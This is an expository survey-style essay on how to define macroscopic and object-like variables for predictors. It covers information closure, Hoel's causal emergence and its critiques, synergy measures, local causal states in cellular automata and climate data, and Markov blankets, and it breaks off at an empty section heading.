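Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, calculates how much computing time this saves an observer who gets a noisy reading of each molecule's chamber. On a supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second, one update of a belief state over all the microstates would take about 14 days with 40 molecules and about 40,000 years with 50. Updating a belief about the count, using only the total of the readings, takes a few femtoseconds. The observer loses some accuracy, because the individual readings carry information about the count that their total doesn't.

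The other case is a Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might store memories. Its neurons are on (+1) or off (−1), and each influences the others through weighted connections. Storing a set of patterns means strengthening the connection between two neurons for each pattern in which they have the same value and weakening it for each pattern in which they differ. A network that starts near a stored pattern then tends to settle into it.

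Here Z is a list of the similarities between the network's current state and each stored pattern, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. With the weights set in this way, the input to neuron j is

$$h_j = \sum_{\mu} p^{\mu}_j Z^{\mu}$$

where $p^{\mu}_j$ is the neuron's value in pattern μ and $Z^{\mu}$ is the similarity to that pattern. The network's state enters only through the similarities, so they predict their own future as well as the full list of neurons does. If 400 neurons store five patterns, five numbers are enough.

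Similarity to a stored picture of a strawberry is much closer to an object variable than a molecule count is. But this variable is closed because the designer built the connections from the pictures. The example shows that a network can run on object-like variables, but not whether training on predictions would produce such a network.

### Why closure does not pick out objects

If the microstate includes a coin that someone tosses every second, the result of the toss has information closure. Neither the coin's past nor anything else predicts the next toss, so both sides of the equation are zero.

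Quantities that never change are also closed. Rosas and colleagues consider a ring of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Each cell counts towards three new cells, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even stays the same. This parity predicts itself perfectly, but it is very unlike an everyday object such as a strawberry, and flipping any single cell would change it. A variable that lumps all the microstates together also predicts itself perfectly. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, mention this case as a weakness of any definition that asks only for consistency between levels. They treat closure as a condition that a coarse description should meet, not as a reason to prefer it.

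Rosas and colleagues address this by comparing epsilon-machines instead of variables. The coin toss and the all-in-one variable both have single-state machines, so they count as trivial, and two exact copies of a process count as one level. This rules out noise, but not the parity on the ring. The parity's machine has two states, because after a random start the parity could be odd or even and a predictor has to store which.

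A larger difficulty is that so many closed levels remain. If ten things in a kitchen move independently, each of the 1,024 ways of choosing some of them gives a closed variable, such as the joint position of the strawberry, the fan and one curtain. Rosas traces many such collections to symmetry. If a set of rearrangements leaves the dynamics of a Markov process unchanged, we get a closed variable by grouping together the states that those rearrangements turn into one another. A smaller set of rearrangements (mathematically, a subgroup) gives a closed variable that is at least as fine. In the Ehrenfest gas, any two molecules are interchangeable, so the total count is closed. If we divide the molecules into fixed blocks and allow swaps only within a block, the list of counts per block is closed too. There are about 10³⁵ ways to divide 40 molecules into blocks, so even this simple gas has at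 least that many closed levels.

Symmetry doesn't obviously lead to variables for objects either. Swapping two identical carbon atoms doesn't change the physics of a kitchen, but a description that ignores such swaps loses only the atoms' labels and still includes every atom's position.

Rosas also tested closed variables in simulations of Hopfield networks, with 20 by 20 neurons, that stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and mirror images. One closed variable records only the evidence for each letter, ignoring orientation, while others also record its reflection or rotation. These variables predicted their own values 250 steps ahead substantially better than random groupings with the same number of values. This is good evidence that closed variables are useful to a predictor, but it doesn't establish which ones to use, because the letter alone and the letter with its orientation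 are both closed.

Rosas and colleagues order the closed levels by coarseness, from the full microstate to a variable with a single value, and describe the result as a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two members have a nearest common member above them and another below. They also call it a sublattice of the lattice of all coarse-grainings. That claim is too strong, because it would mean that two closed variables taken together are always closed. Suppose two lamps each turn red or green at random every second, and a hidden switch, also reset at random every second, decides whether their next colours will match. Each lamp is closed on its own because it behaves like a fair coin, but the pair is not closed, because the position of the switch helps to predict it. So collecting closed variables isn't enough to give a predictor a closed model of a room.

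### Approximate closure

Everyday objects don't have exact closure. The strawberry's position fails at once if the strawberry is rolling, since its velocity matters. Adding the missing variables is the natural repair. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) does this for the Ising model, a standard model of interacting magnetic spins. The overall magnetisation doesn't carry enough information to predict itself, so the method trains a neural network to find extra "closure variables" that do the job together with it. (Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of an Ising model is exactly closed, but they assume that rearranging the spins never changes the energy, as when every spin interacts equally with every other.)

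But each added variable must also be predicted. To predict how far the strawberry rolls, we might add its softness, but to predict its softness we would need its temperature, and then the temperature of the air. If we kept adding variables this way, we would end up back at the microstate, so to get a useful description we have to stop earlier and accept some error.

Liu and Zhang define a *closure defect* to measure that error. One can let a microstate evolve and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain first and then apply the coarse rule. The defect is the largest difference between the two outcomes over all the microstates under consideration. Suppose the coarse rule for the altered four-state chain moves from A to B with probability 0.2. It is wrong by 0.1 for a1 and a2 and exactly right for b1 and b2, so the defect is 0.1. The value 0.2 also minimises the sum of squared discrepancies,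 the criterion in *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026). Knowing the exact microstate reduces the uncertainty about the next letter by only about 0.02 bits.

Small errors could still build up. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove that the error of a merged chain grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Applying a Markov chain to two distributions never increases the difference between them, so existing errors don't grow, and each step can add only a new error. For the letters in our example, the same argument gives an error bound of 0.1 per step. After ten steps the total bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

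The actual error stays much lower because each step of the coarse chain shrinks any existing error to 0.6 of its size, so the total can never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. In the long run, the chain spends half its time in B under the coarse rule, compared with a true figure of 48.5%. *Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics* (2011) derives general bounds that hold for all time, in terms of the second-largest singular values of the transition matrices. For the coarse rule here, that value is the same 0.6.

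Whether errors fade in this way depends on the object's surroundings. A strawberry in a bowl rolls back to the bottom, so a mistake about where it was soon stops mattering. On a flat tray, nothing corrects the mistake. If the strawberry is balanced on the edge of the table, differences too small to see determine whether it falls. One such case makes the worst-case defect very large, but these cases are rare, so the average loss in bits hardly changes. Whether the strawberry's position is closed therefore depends on the range of situations, the time horizon and the tolerance for error, which the physics of the kitchen doesn't determine.

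## Does causal emergence single out the right scale?

Closure leaves a huge number of candidate variables, so a score for ranking them would help. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed one that measures how strongly a system's present state determines its next state. They computed it for the microstates and for every possible coarse-graining, and looked for the description with the highest score. Sometimes a coarse description scores highest, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that even the most detailed microscopic model can't fully capture some causal structure.

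The score is *effective information*, or EI. Imagine an experimenter who sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records what state comes next. If $P_i$ is the distribution of next states after setting state i, and $\bar{P}$ is the average of these distributions, then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(P_i\,\|\,\bar{P})$$

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state the experimenter sets and the state that follows. For a system with $n$ states, it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 n$ bits when each state always leads to a different next state. EI is zero when every state leads to the same distribution over next states, because setting the state then makes no difference.

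Suppose a strawberry sits either in a bowl, which has three positions, or in a cup. Someone keeps shaking the bowl, so a strawberry in it is equally likely to be at any of the three positions a second later. A strawberry in the cup stays there. If the experimenter tries all four positions equally often, $\bar{P}$ gives each of them 1/4. Setting one of the bowl positions raises the probability of each bowl position from 1/4 to 1/3, a divergence of $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. Setting the cup raises its probability from 1/4 to 1, a divergence of 2 bits. The average is

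$$EI = \tfrac{3}{4}(0.415) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Merging the three bowl positions gives a coarse description with two states, "bowl" and "cup". Each state always leads to itself, so EI is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse description has more causal power than the complete one.

Hoel explains the increase by writing EI as $\log_2 n$ times a fraction called the *effectiveness*. Merging cuts $\log_2 n$ from 2 to 1, but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1 because the random movement inside the bowl no longer counts as uncertainty. Merging can also raise EI in a system without randomness, if several states lead to the same successor. In Hoel's example of six connected AND gates, EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits.

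### Where the extra information comes from

The two experiments differ in how often they put the strawberry in the cup. The microscopic experiment does so a quarter of the time, and the macroscopic one half the time. If we set "bowl" with probability 3/4 and "cup" with probability 1/4, as the microscopic experiment implies, the coarse description scores

$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

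This is the same as the microscopic score. We can also match the experiments the other way round by setting each bowl position with probability 1/6 and the cup with probability 1/2. The microscopic description then also scores 1 bit.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published this criticism in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, using a similar eight-state example that scores 0.54 bits before merging and 1 bit after. He calls the gain a normalisation issue. If the macroscopic probabilities have to follow from the microscopic ones, no coarse-graining can score higher than the microstate, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

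The microscopic score also depends on how finely we divide the bowl. If we distinguish 999 positions in it instead of three, EI falls to about 0.011 bits, while the coarse description still scores 1 bit. The apparent causal emergence grows from 0.19 bits to 0.99, although the strawberry stays in the cup just as it did before. This is a serious problem for any comparison of raw EI between levels.

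Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replies that Aaronson's rule would make macroscopic causes depend on irrelevant details. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microstates in each. In practice, someone testing the switch tries both positions equally often, as in a randomised trial. Hoel thinks it is no better to use the macroscopic probabilities at the microscopic level, because that treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale.

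The reply gives a good reason to use equal weights when studying the switch. But it doesn't show that the microscopic description is missing any information, because a microscopic record of the same experiment would contain everything in the macroscopic one. Hoel acknowledges that nobody has proved that EI is the unique or best measure of causation, and he considers this a stronger objection than Aaronson's.

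Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, trace further problems to the equal weights and to averaging within macrostates. Setting a macrostate means setting one of its microstates at random, so the intervention is ambiguous if those microstates have different effects. For example, in our altered four-state chain, which is no longer lumpable, the chance of moving to B is 0.1 from a1 and 0.3 from a2. Setting the chain to A therefore gives a chance of 0.2 only if we set a1 and a2 equally often.

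They also object that the order of coarse-graining and skipping time steps can change the result. In the same chain, the chance of going from B to A in two steps is 32% if we merge the states first and apply the coarse rule twice, but 33% if we follow the microstates for two steps and then merge.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) objects to the claim that anything new emerges. Putting the strawberry in the bowl always puts it at some particular position in the bowl, so every macroscopic intervention is also a microscopic one. For Dewhurst, EI shows when a coarse description is more informative to someone trying to explain or control a system, but it doesn't show that the system has extra causal powers at that level.

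### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces EI as the foundation of the theory and starts instead from two "causal primitives" that appear in many existing measures of causation. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is $P(e\mid c)$, the probability that e follows c. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability that e occurs without c. In our example, being in the cup now has sufficiency 1 and necessity 1 for being in the cup next. Being at the first bowl position now has sufficiency 1/3 for being at the second next. Its necessity is 7/9, because the other three positions lead to the second with an average probability of 2/9.

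To score a whole description, Hoel uses information-theoretic versions of these quantities, called determinism and specificity. Their sum minus 1 is the CP score, which simplifies to

$$CP = \frac{I(\text{present state};\text{next state})}{\log_2 n}$$

With equal weights, CP is the effectiveness from the original theory, so the new score measures information as a fraction of the maximum n states could carry.

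The new theory also no longer looks for a single winning level. It follows a path from the microstate through successively coarser descriptions and credits each step with the change in CP it brings. Here is the path for the bowl and cup:

| Description | States | EI (bits) | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four positions | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | – |
| Two bowl positions merged | 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
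| All three bowl positions merged | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The microscopic description still contributes 0.41, and the coarser ones add to it. Hoel calls a system "top-heavy" if most of the gain comes near the coarse end of the path, as it does here.

A system usually has many such paths. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) therefore compares each coarse-graining with all the finer ones it can be built from, and keeps it only if it scores higher than all of them. In one five-state example, a single state feeds into a cycle of two states, which leads to two final states. Only five of the 52 possible coarse-grainings pass this test, and the largest gain comes from the intuitive division into source, cycle and end. Checking every coarse-graining quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so Jansma and Hoel sample paths for systems of 40 states.

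Hoel correctly says that the new theory can detect emergence without equal weights. If we set "bowl" with probability 3/4 and "cup" with probability 1/4, CP still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 when we merge the bowl positions. But the information is 0.81 bits before and after the merge, and CP doubles only because the divisor falls from 2 to 1. By Aaronson's argument, the information can't increase when the weights match, so any gain in CP must come from having fewer states. In that case, CP measures how compactly a description carries its information. Compactness is useful, but Hoel's stated aim was to show what macroscales add beyond compression.

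The new theory handles ambiguous interventions better. Hoel discards any coarse-graining whose predictions differ from the microscopic model's over the next five steps, which would exclude the altered four-state chain. But Jansma and Hoel drop this requirement, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results.

If the strawberry's turntable and the fan above it both turn steadily, each of the 64 microstates has its own successor. EI is 6 bits for the microstate and only 3 for the strawberry's slot. CP is already at its maximum of 1 for the microstate, so no coarse description can improve on that. Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears in a system like this, but argues that most causal models in science are very different. But this kind of system is the relevant one for a predictor that sees every particle in a deterministic, reversible world.

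If the fan jumps to a random position every second, the microstate and the slot both have an EI of 3 bits, so the original theory finds no emergence. But CP is 0.5 for the microstate and 1 for the slot. Only variables that ignore the fan can reach 1, and Hoel's rule for ties is to keep as many states as possible, which selects the slot. The new theory therefore picks out the strawberry, even though its definition doesn't refer to strawberries. This works because the strawberry is predictable and the fan is random, and the score doesn't separate them when both are predictable.

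### Information held jointly by the parts

Another approach is to test whether a whole predicts its own future better than its parts do. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work, which divides the information that several variables carry about a target into three kinds. *Redundant* information is carried by more than one variable, *unique* information by only one, and *synergistic* information is available only from several variables together. For instance, if a lamp is on when exactly one of two randomly set switches is up, the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, but the positions of both determine whether it is on.

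Calculating all these terms becomes impractical for large systems. Researchers therefore often use a simpler quantity, which Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, write for single parts as

$$\Psi(V) = I(V_t;V_{t'}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i_t;V_{t'})$$

Here V is a macrovariable, the $X^i$ are the parts of the system, and t′ is later than t. If Ψ is positive, V carries more information about its own future than the total from the parts taken one at a time. Calculating Ψ doesn't require a search through all possible coarse-grainings, but someone has to supply V.

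Ψ can be misleading when the parts share information. Suppose a strawberry is equally likely to be red or green and keeps its colour, which three patches of its skin all show. The colour carries 1 bit about its own future, and each patch carries that same bit, so the formula subtracts it three times and gives Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2. In a large system, this repeated subtraction can hide real synergy.

Sas and colleagues correct for it in stages. They first add back n − 1 times the information that all n parts share, which brings the score for the three patches to zero. Later stages correct for information shared by smaller groups. These take more computation, and researchers can choose how many stages to apply. Sas and colleagues detected emergence in simulated and real flocks with this method.

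The strawberry's colour correctly scores zero, because no information about it requires looking at several patches together. But people often recognise an object from any of several parts, and this measure gives no credit to a variable that can be read from any one of them. It gives the highest possible score to the parity of the ring of cells. After a random start, no single cell reveals anything about the parity, so Ψ is the full 1 bit that the parity carries about its own future. Synergy may be a reasonable definition of emergence, but it is a poor guide to finding variables for everyday objects.

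EI ranks the same ring differently. With ten cells, each pattern has a different successor, so the full description scores 10 bits and the parity only 1. Liu and Zhang note that measures of emergence can produce conflicting rankings like these, and that more than one coarse-graining can be best under a single measure.

### Would a predictor adopt the best-scoring description?

These measures score descriptions of a system and don't describe how a model learns. Hoel explicitly separates causation from prediction. One could predict a thermostat's reading from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the room, but Hoel considers the temperature a better answer to what caused the reading, because many other arrangements of the particles would have produced the same one. That argument gives no reason to expect a predictive model to use the temperature if the particles give equally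 good forecasts.

In the bowl example, a predictor with limited memory might well merge the three bowl positions. They belong to the same causal state, so merging them doesn't reduce accuracy, and we can explain the merging without EI.

The two criteria conflict in another of Hoel's examples. Seven states lead to one another with differing probabilities, and an eighth leads only to itself. Merging the seven raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1. But if the chain starts in a random state, a predictor that records only the group loses about 0.26 bits of information about the next microstate. Training on prediction would favour keeping the distinctions that maximising EI removes.

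Training also weights situations by how often they occur in the data. If only one recording in a million has the strawberry in the cup, remembering whether it is there improves the average forecast by about 0.00002 bits. EI gives the two cases equal weight, so the distinction still counts for 1 bit. A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper defended the equal weights for studying a mechanism in its own right, but recommended other measures for studying how a system actually behaves, which is what a network trained on recordings learns from.

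We should therefore expect a trained model to adopt the best-scoring description only if its training rewards whatever the score measures. A memory limit might do this for CP, because CP favours descriptions that carry a lot of information with few states. Designers can also include the score in the training objective, and Hoel cites methods that look for emergence in data by maximising EI. But if a network finds a high-scoring variable because it was trained to do so, that is little evidence about networks trained only to predict.

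Researchers have also applied these measures to neural networks, rather than to systems like the kitchen. Hoel cites a 2020 study by Scythia Marrow and colleagues in which EI changed as a network learned. Sas and colleagues cite studies that use Ψ to examine networks' internal dynamics and how networks form useful representations. A high score could show that a group of neurons works as a unit, but someone would have to compare the unit's activity with the strawberry's location to find out whether it tracks the strawberry.

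## How can separate objects be found in a field of local variables?

Closure and causal emergence are both ways to rate variables that someone has already proposed. When we asked whether the strawberry's slot was closed, we had already decided that the kitchen contained a strawberry and where it began and ended. Temperature doesn't raise this problem, because it describes the whole glass of water. But an object has a place and an edge, it lasts while it moves, and there can be several of the same kind. To find objects without naming them first, we have to start from a *field*, which has a value at every point in space and time, such as the air pressure throughout a room.

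Thermodynamics has no general rule for picking out the structures in a field. Physicists long hoped to show that the patterns in driven systems, such as the rolling cells in a heated fluid, are those that produce the most or the least thermodynamic entropy. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) gives a simple counterexample, a rod heated at one end. The temperature falls in a straight line from the hot end to the cold end, but it would follow an exponential curve if entropy production were at an extremum.

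### Light cones

Causal states, as defined so far, don't help much either. As with the webcam, a whole field has far too many possible configurations to gather statistics on. Even with unlimited data, each causal state would describe the whole field and would have no location in it.

Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, therefore give every point its own past and future. They assume that influence spreads through the field no faster than some speed c. The *past light cone* of a point contains the point itself and every earlier value that was close enough to affect it. The *future light cone* contains every later value that the point could affect. For a point at place r and time t,

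$$L^-(r,t) = \{X(r',t') : t' \le t,\ |r'-r| \le c\,(t-t')\}$$

$$L^+(r,t) = \{X(r',t') : t' > t,\ |r'-r| \le c\,(t'-t)\}$$

Two past light cones belong to the same *local causal state* if they give the same probabilities for the future light cone:

$$\ell \sim \ell' \iff P(L^+\mid \ell) = P(L^+\mid \ell')$$

This is the earlier rule for causal states, applied to cones instead of whole histories. The change matters most in a deterministic world, where perfect prediction of everything gave us back the complete microstate. A past cone contains only one point of the present. What happens next also depends on the present values of that point's neighbours, which the cone doesn't include, so the forecast is usually probabilistic, and different past cones can lead to the same forecast.

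### Particles in rule 54

Rupe and Crutchfield tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. In rule 54, one of the 256 possible rules, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1 and otherwise stays the same.

After a random start, much of the row settles into a repeating pattern:

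| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 0001 0001 |
| 1 | 1011 1011 1011 |
| 2 | 0100 0100 0100 |
| 3 | 1110 1110 1110 |
| 4 | 0001 0001 0001 |

The row alternates between a phase with one 1 in every four cells and a phase with three 1s. After two steps the pattern has shifted sideways by two cells, and after four steps it is back where it started.

The analysis uses only a record of the cells, not the rule that produced them. For every cell at every step, Rupe and Crutchfield take the past and future cones to a depth of three steps. A past cone of that depth has 16 cells, but the seven oldest determine the other nine, so at most 128 past cones can occur. Rupe and Crutchfield group the past cones that lead to the same distribution of future cones. Each group is a local causal state, and they replace every cell in the record with the label of its state.

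In the repeating region, the labels run A, B, C, D along one row and E, F, G, H along the next. A pattern of 0s and 1s needs eight labels here because cells with the same value can have different futures. In 0001, the middle 0 stays 0 on the next step, while the 0s on either side of each 1 become 1.

A *domain* is a region whose labels repeat at fixed intervals in both space and time. For rule 54, they repeat every four cells and every four steps. A *coherent structure* is a connected patch of non-domain labels with domain on either side. It must still be there at the next step, having moved no further than influence could have travelled.

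Rule 54 has four kinds of coherent structure, which Rupe and Crutchfield call particles. The α particle is large and stays in place, while γ⁺ moves right and γ⁻ moves left. Each γ is a boundary between two stretches of domain, one in the 0001 phase and the other in the 1110 phase. When a γ⁺ meets a γ⁻, the stretch of domain between them shrinks to nothing and they form the fourth particle, β. Some of the labels from the two γs remain inside β, along with patches of domain in the opposite phase to the surroundings, so Rupe and Crutchfield describe β as a bound state of two γs. The γs are hard to see in the raw pattern of 0s and 1s, and the input contained no description of them.

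### How much the method finds by itself

Researchers had already catalogued these four particles with a different method, so the results can be checked against that catalogue. The older method looks for sets of rows that the rule eventually maps back onto themselves, then builds a filter that marks every cell that doesn't fit. It requires the rule, and researchers find the sets by proposing candidates and testing them. For rule 54, the two methods agree exactly on the domain and closely on the particles. The local causal states cover each particle's full width, while the filter, which scans the row in one direction, marks only about half of it.

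Rule 18 is a harder test because its domain looks random. Every second cell must be 0, and the cells in between can be either 0 or 1. Local causal states show this order as a checkerboard of two labels. But when Rupe and Crutchfield remove the domain, more than the particles is left, for reasons they leave to future work. To isolate the particles, they have to apply the definition of a coherent structure explicitly, keeping only labels that stay localised and persist. This leaves one kind of particle, which moves left and right at random and disappears when it meets another.

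The older filter has a different problem with rule 18. It identifies the particle as a pair of 1s with an even number of 0s between them. That gap can grow to any size in a single step, which is faster than influence can travel, and local causal states can't describe a structure that grows so fast. The two methods agree well if the older filter's particles are also limited to the speed at which influence can travel.

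I think this is strong evidence that particles can be recovered from predictive structure. But the predictions supply only the labels. The researchers supply the idea that an object is a lasting departure from a regular background, as well as the depth of the cones and the speed of influence. In *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2006) had earlier estimated local causal states in much the same way, but used them to calculate a measure of complexity at each point. Rupe and Crutchfield object that a map of complexity helps a viewer notice structures but can't be used to tell one type from another.

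### Vortices and weather

In a fluid, the values are real numbers, so no two light cones are identical. In *DisCo*, Rupe, Kumar and colleagues (2019) first cluster cones with similar values, then merge clusters with similar futures. This takes a lot of memory, because each grid point appears in many cones. In their largest run, 580 gigabytes of simulated climate data became 89.5 terabytes of light cones, which 1,024 supercomputer nodes processed in 6.6 minutes. Each past cone held 84 numbers in that run and 4,495 in their study of turbulence.

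The method picked out vortices in simulated turbulence and, less cleanly, Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The results depended on the settings. Using ten clusters of past cones showed fine detail in the background flow, while using four clusters and weighting older and newer values equally isolated the vortices. A different clustering algorithm never isolated them. The team also could not pick out weather systems from water vapour alone, which they compare to describing a hurricane as just a local concentration of water vapour.

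Rupe, Kashinath and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Extreme Weather Events Using Universal Representations of Emergent Organization*, added wind speeds and used cones that follow the flow. They also checked the vortices they found in two-dimensional turbulence against a known rate of decline. Vortices that spin the same way merge in pairs, and the number left at time t is proportional to $t^{-\nu}$. The accepted value of ν is 0.71 to 0.75, and they got 0.91. At that rate, about 12% of the vortices would remain after a tenfold increase in time, rather than 18–20%. The method sometimes relabelled a vortex as background before it had merged with another, which is a serious error for anyone who wants a variable that tracks one object over time.

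Weather structures have no agreed definition to test against, so the team compared their results with TECA, software that marks hurricanes and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) using rules written by experts. Local causal states outside the background covered 82% of the points that TECA marked. They also covered many points that TECA didn't, and these were closely associated with heavy rain. Outside the tropics, 78% of the most extreme rainfall (the top 0.1%) fell in regions the new method marked, compared with 51% for TECA.

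A method that marks more of the map will catch more rain by chance, so this comparison doesn't show that the new method is better. But worldwide, the new method covered 45% of the top tenth of rainfall and 75% of the top thousandth. If the marked regions had nothing to do with rain, those figures should be about equal, so the regions do seem to be related to heavy rain. A person still has to look at the labels and decide which ones mean "hurricane".

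At this scale, memory still limits how much data the program can use, but Rupe and colleagues also published a sample of turbulence data small enough to analyse on a laptop.

### Objects as things with a boundary

A rival definition starts from an object's edge. Let z stand for the variables inside a region, b for those on its boundary and s for everything else. The boundary is a *Markov blanket* if the inside and outside are independent once we know it:

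$$p(s,z\mid b) = p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b)$$

For example, if someone knew everything that happened at a cell's membrane, further facts about the surrounding fluid wouldn't help them predict the cell's interior. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made this idea central to the *free energy principle*, a theory of how things persist in a changing environment. Bruineberg and colleagues objected that a Markov blanket can be either a feature of someone's statistical model or a real boundary in the world. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts this distinction and the danger of using features of a model to make claims about real boundaries.

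A more basic problem is that every particle has a blanket at every moment, as Beck and Ramstead (2025) point out in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. The blanket consists of whatever directly affects the particle, whatever the particle directly affects, and whatever else directly affects the things it affects. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a second requirement, that the best blankets give the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm labels each particle or measurement as object, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. It summarises each group with a few variables and allows the object and environment to affect each other only through the boundary. They run it at least ten times from different starting points and keep the result that scores best on a combined measure of fit and simplicity.

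Beck and Ramstead tried the method on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a knock along the row. In the most common solution, the object was whichever balls were swinging, first on one side and then on the other, and the environment was the balls at rest. In another, the resting balls were the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Beck and Ramstead consider both solutions consistent with how people see the toy. That seems fair as a description of its motion, but most people would also say that the toy contains five balls, and neither solution identifies five separate objects.

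The algorithm also separated the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor, a path traced by a single point that loops around one centre and then the other. It labelled the point "object" in the left lobe and "environment" in the right. This is a useful way to divide the point's behaviour, but calling one half an object is odd.

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the blanket condition directly on things that look like objects. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, small spots form, take in one chemical, release the other, divide and die. Across about 96,000 observations, the average concentration in a spot's core shared about 0.11 bits of information with the average concentration in a ring just outside the spot. If the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge were a blanket, the two concentrations would share no information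 once that flow was known.

Instead, the shared information rose by 73%, to about 0.19 bits. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so once we know the flow, a high concentration on one side suggests a high one on the other. Knowing the concentrations at the edge reduced the shared information by only 19%. It took a band of the surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius to screen the inside from what lay beyond. Any field with short-range influence would give the same result, so we learn little about the spot from the band.

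Pearson's test uses averages at a single moment, while Beck and Ramstead's condition applies to the boundary's whole history, so the test doesn't refute them. Beck and Ramstead themselves note that a system can meet their condition without having a blanket in its long-run statistics. But Pearson's result shows that a visible edge needn't be a statistical boundary, even when it surrounds something that feeds and reproduces.

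### Waves, flames and replaced matter

A wave crosses a pond while the water mostly stays where it is, and a flame burns new gas every moment. Critics of the free energy principle have used candle flames as examples of things without a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) argues in response that nearly all systems with enough dimensions have blankets, if we count "soft" blankets that let some influence through. A flame may then have a blanket, but having one would be almost useless for telling a flame from anything else.

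Beck and Ramstead's moving labels handle flames better. They simulated a flame travelling along a fuse and recorded the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 points. In the best-scoring solution, the object was the burning zone and the boundary was its front and back edges. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead. Even in the best solution, the object's own variable mostly tracked the heat released, and the flame's position appeared in the variable for the environment.

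The light-cone method handles moving patterns more simply, because its definition of a coherent structure doesn't depend on matter. A γ particle travels along the row although no cell moves, and a hurricane can keep its labels while air flows through it. I know of no test of this method on a burning fuse, but a flame between burned and unburned fuse has the same form as a γ between two phases of a domain.

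Objects that change gradually are harder to identify. Beck and Ramstead also simulated a swarm of particles that forms something like a cell, with a membrane and nucleus. The membrane later grows rotating arms and the nucleus tightens. Their algorithm found five objects: the early disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably count the two membranes as one membrane at different ages.

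Ordinary objects raise a different problem. A strawberry keeps most of its matter from one minute to the next, but a cluttered kitchen has no repeating background for it to stand out from. If the strawberry is a large, even patch of red on a plain plate, the strawberry and the plate both have regular labels, and someone has to decide which is the background. Rupe and Crutchfield also warn that their method is not a general way to divide up images, because it requires influence to spread locally. Video from a webcam doesn't meet this requirement, since nudging the camera changes every pixel at once.

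### Predicting without particles

A predictor doesn't have to represent particles just because its statistics contain them. Rule 54 can be written as a table of eight entries, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours. A program that stores this table and the current row predicts every later row perfectly without a variable for any γ particle. It is also simpler than a program that uses local causal states, which needs eight labels for the domain alone, while the original row needs two values.

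A program that did use local causal states would still store one label per cell. To get from those labels to "a γ is moving right at cell 40", someone has to find the repeating background and group the cells that differ from it. Beck and Ramstead's model does have separate variables for each object, but only because they designed it that way, allowing for up to 11 objects in the simulated cell before giving the model any data. The case for using particles is stronger when a program must predict the row a thousand steps ahead and doesn't have enough computing time to work out every row in between.

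## Why would a predictor with limited memory and computing power track objects?

Suppose a program has to predict a 64-cell row of rule 54 a thousand steps ahead. It could apply the eight-entry rule a thousand times, which needs very little code but a lot of computing. It could look up the answer in a table of every possible starting row, which takes almost no computing but needs 2⁶⁴ entries. Or it could find the particles in the row, move each one at its usual speed and work out what happens when they meet. The code for this would be longer than the rule but much shorter than the table, and it might run much faster than simulating every step.

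A predictor can be limited in model size, computation per prediction and memory, which is the number of bits it carries forward from what it has seen. A simulation of rule 54 has to hold all 64 cells, while a list of a few particles and their positions may be shorter. Limits on each of these resources can favour different variables. *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, James and colleagues, 2014) accordingly describes causal states as the unique smallest macrostates only where accuracy matters a great deal and the amount of computation hardly matters.

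### Which bits to forget first

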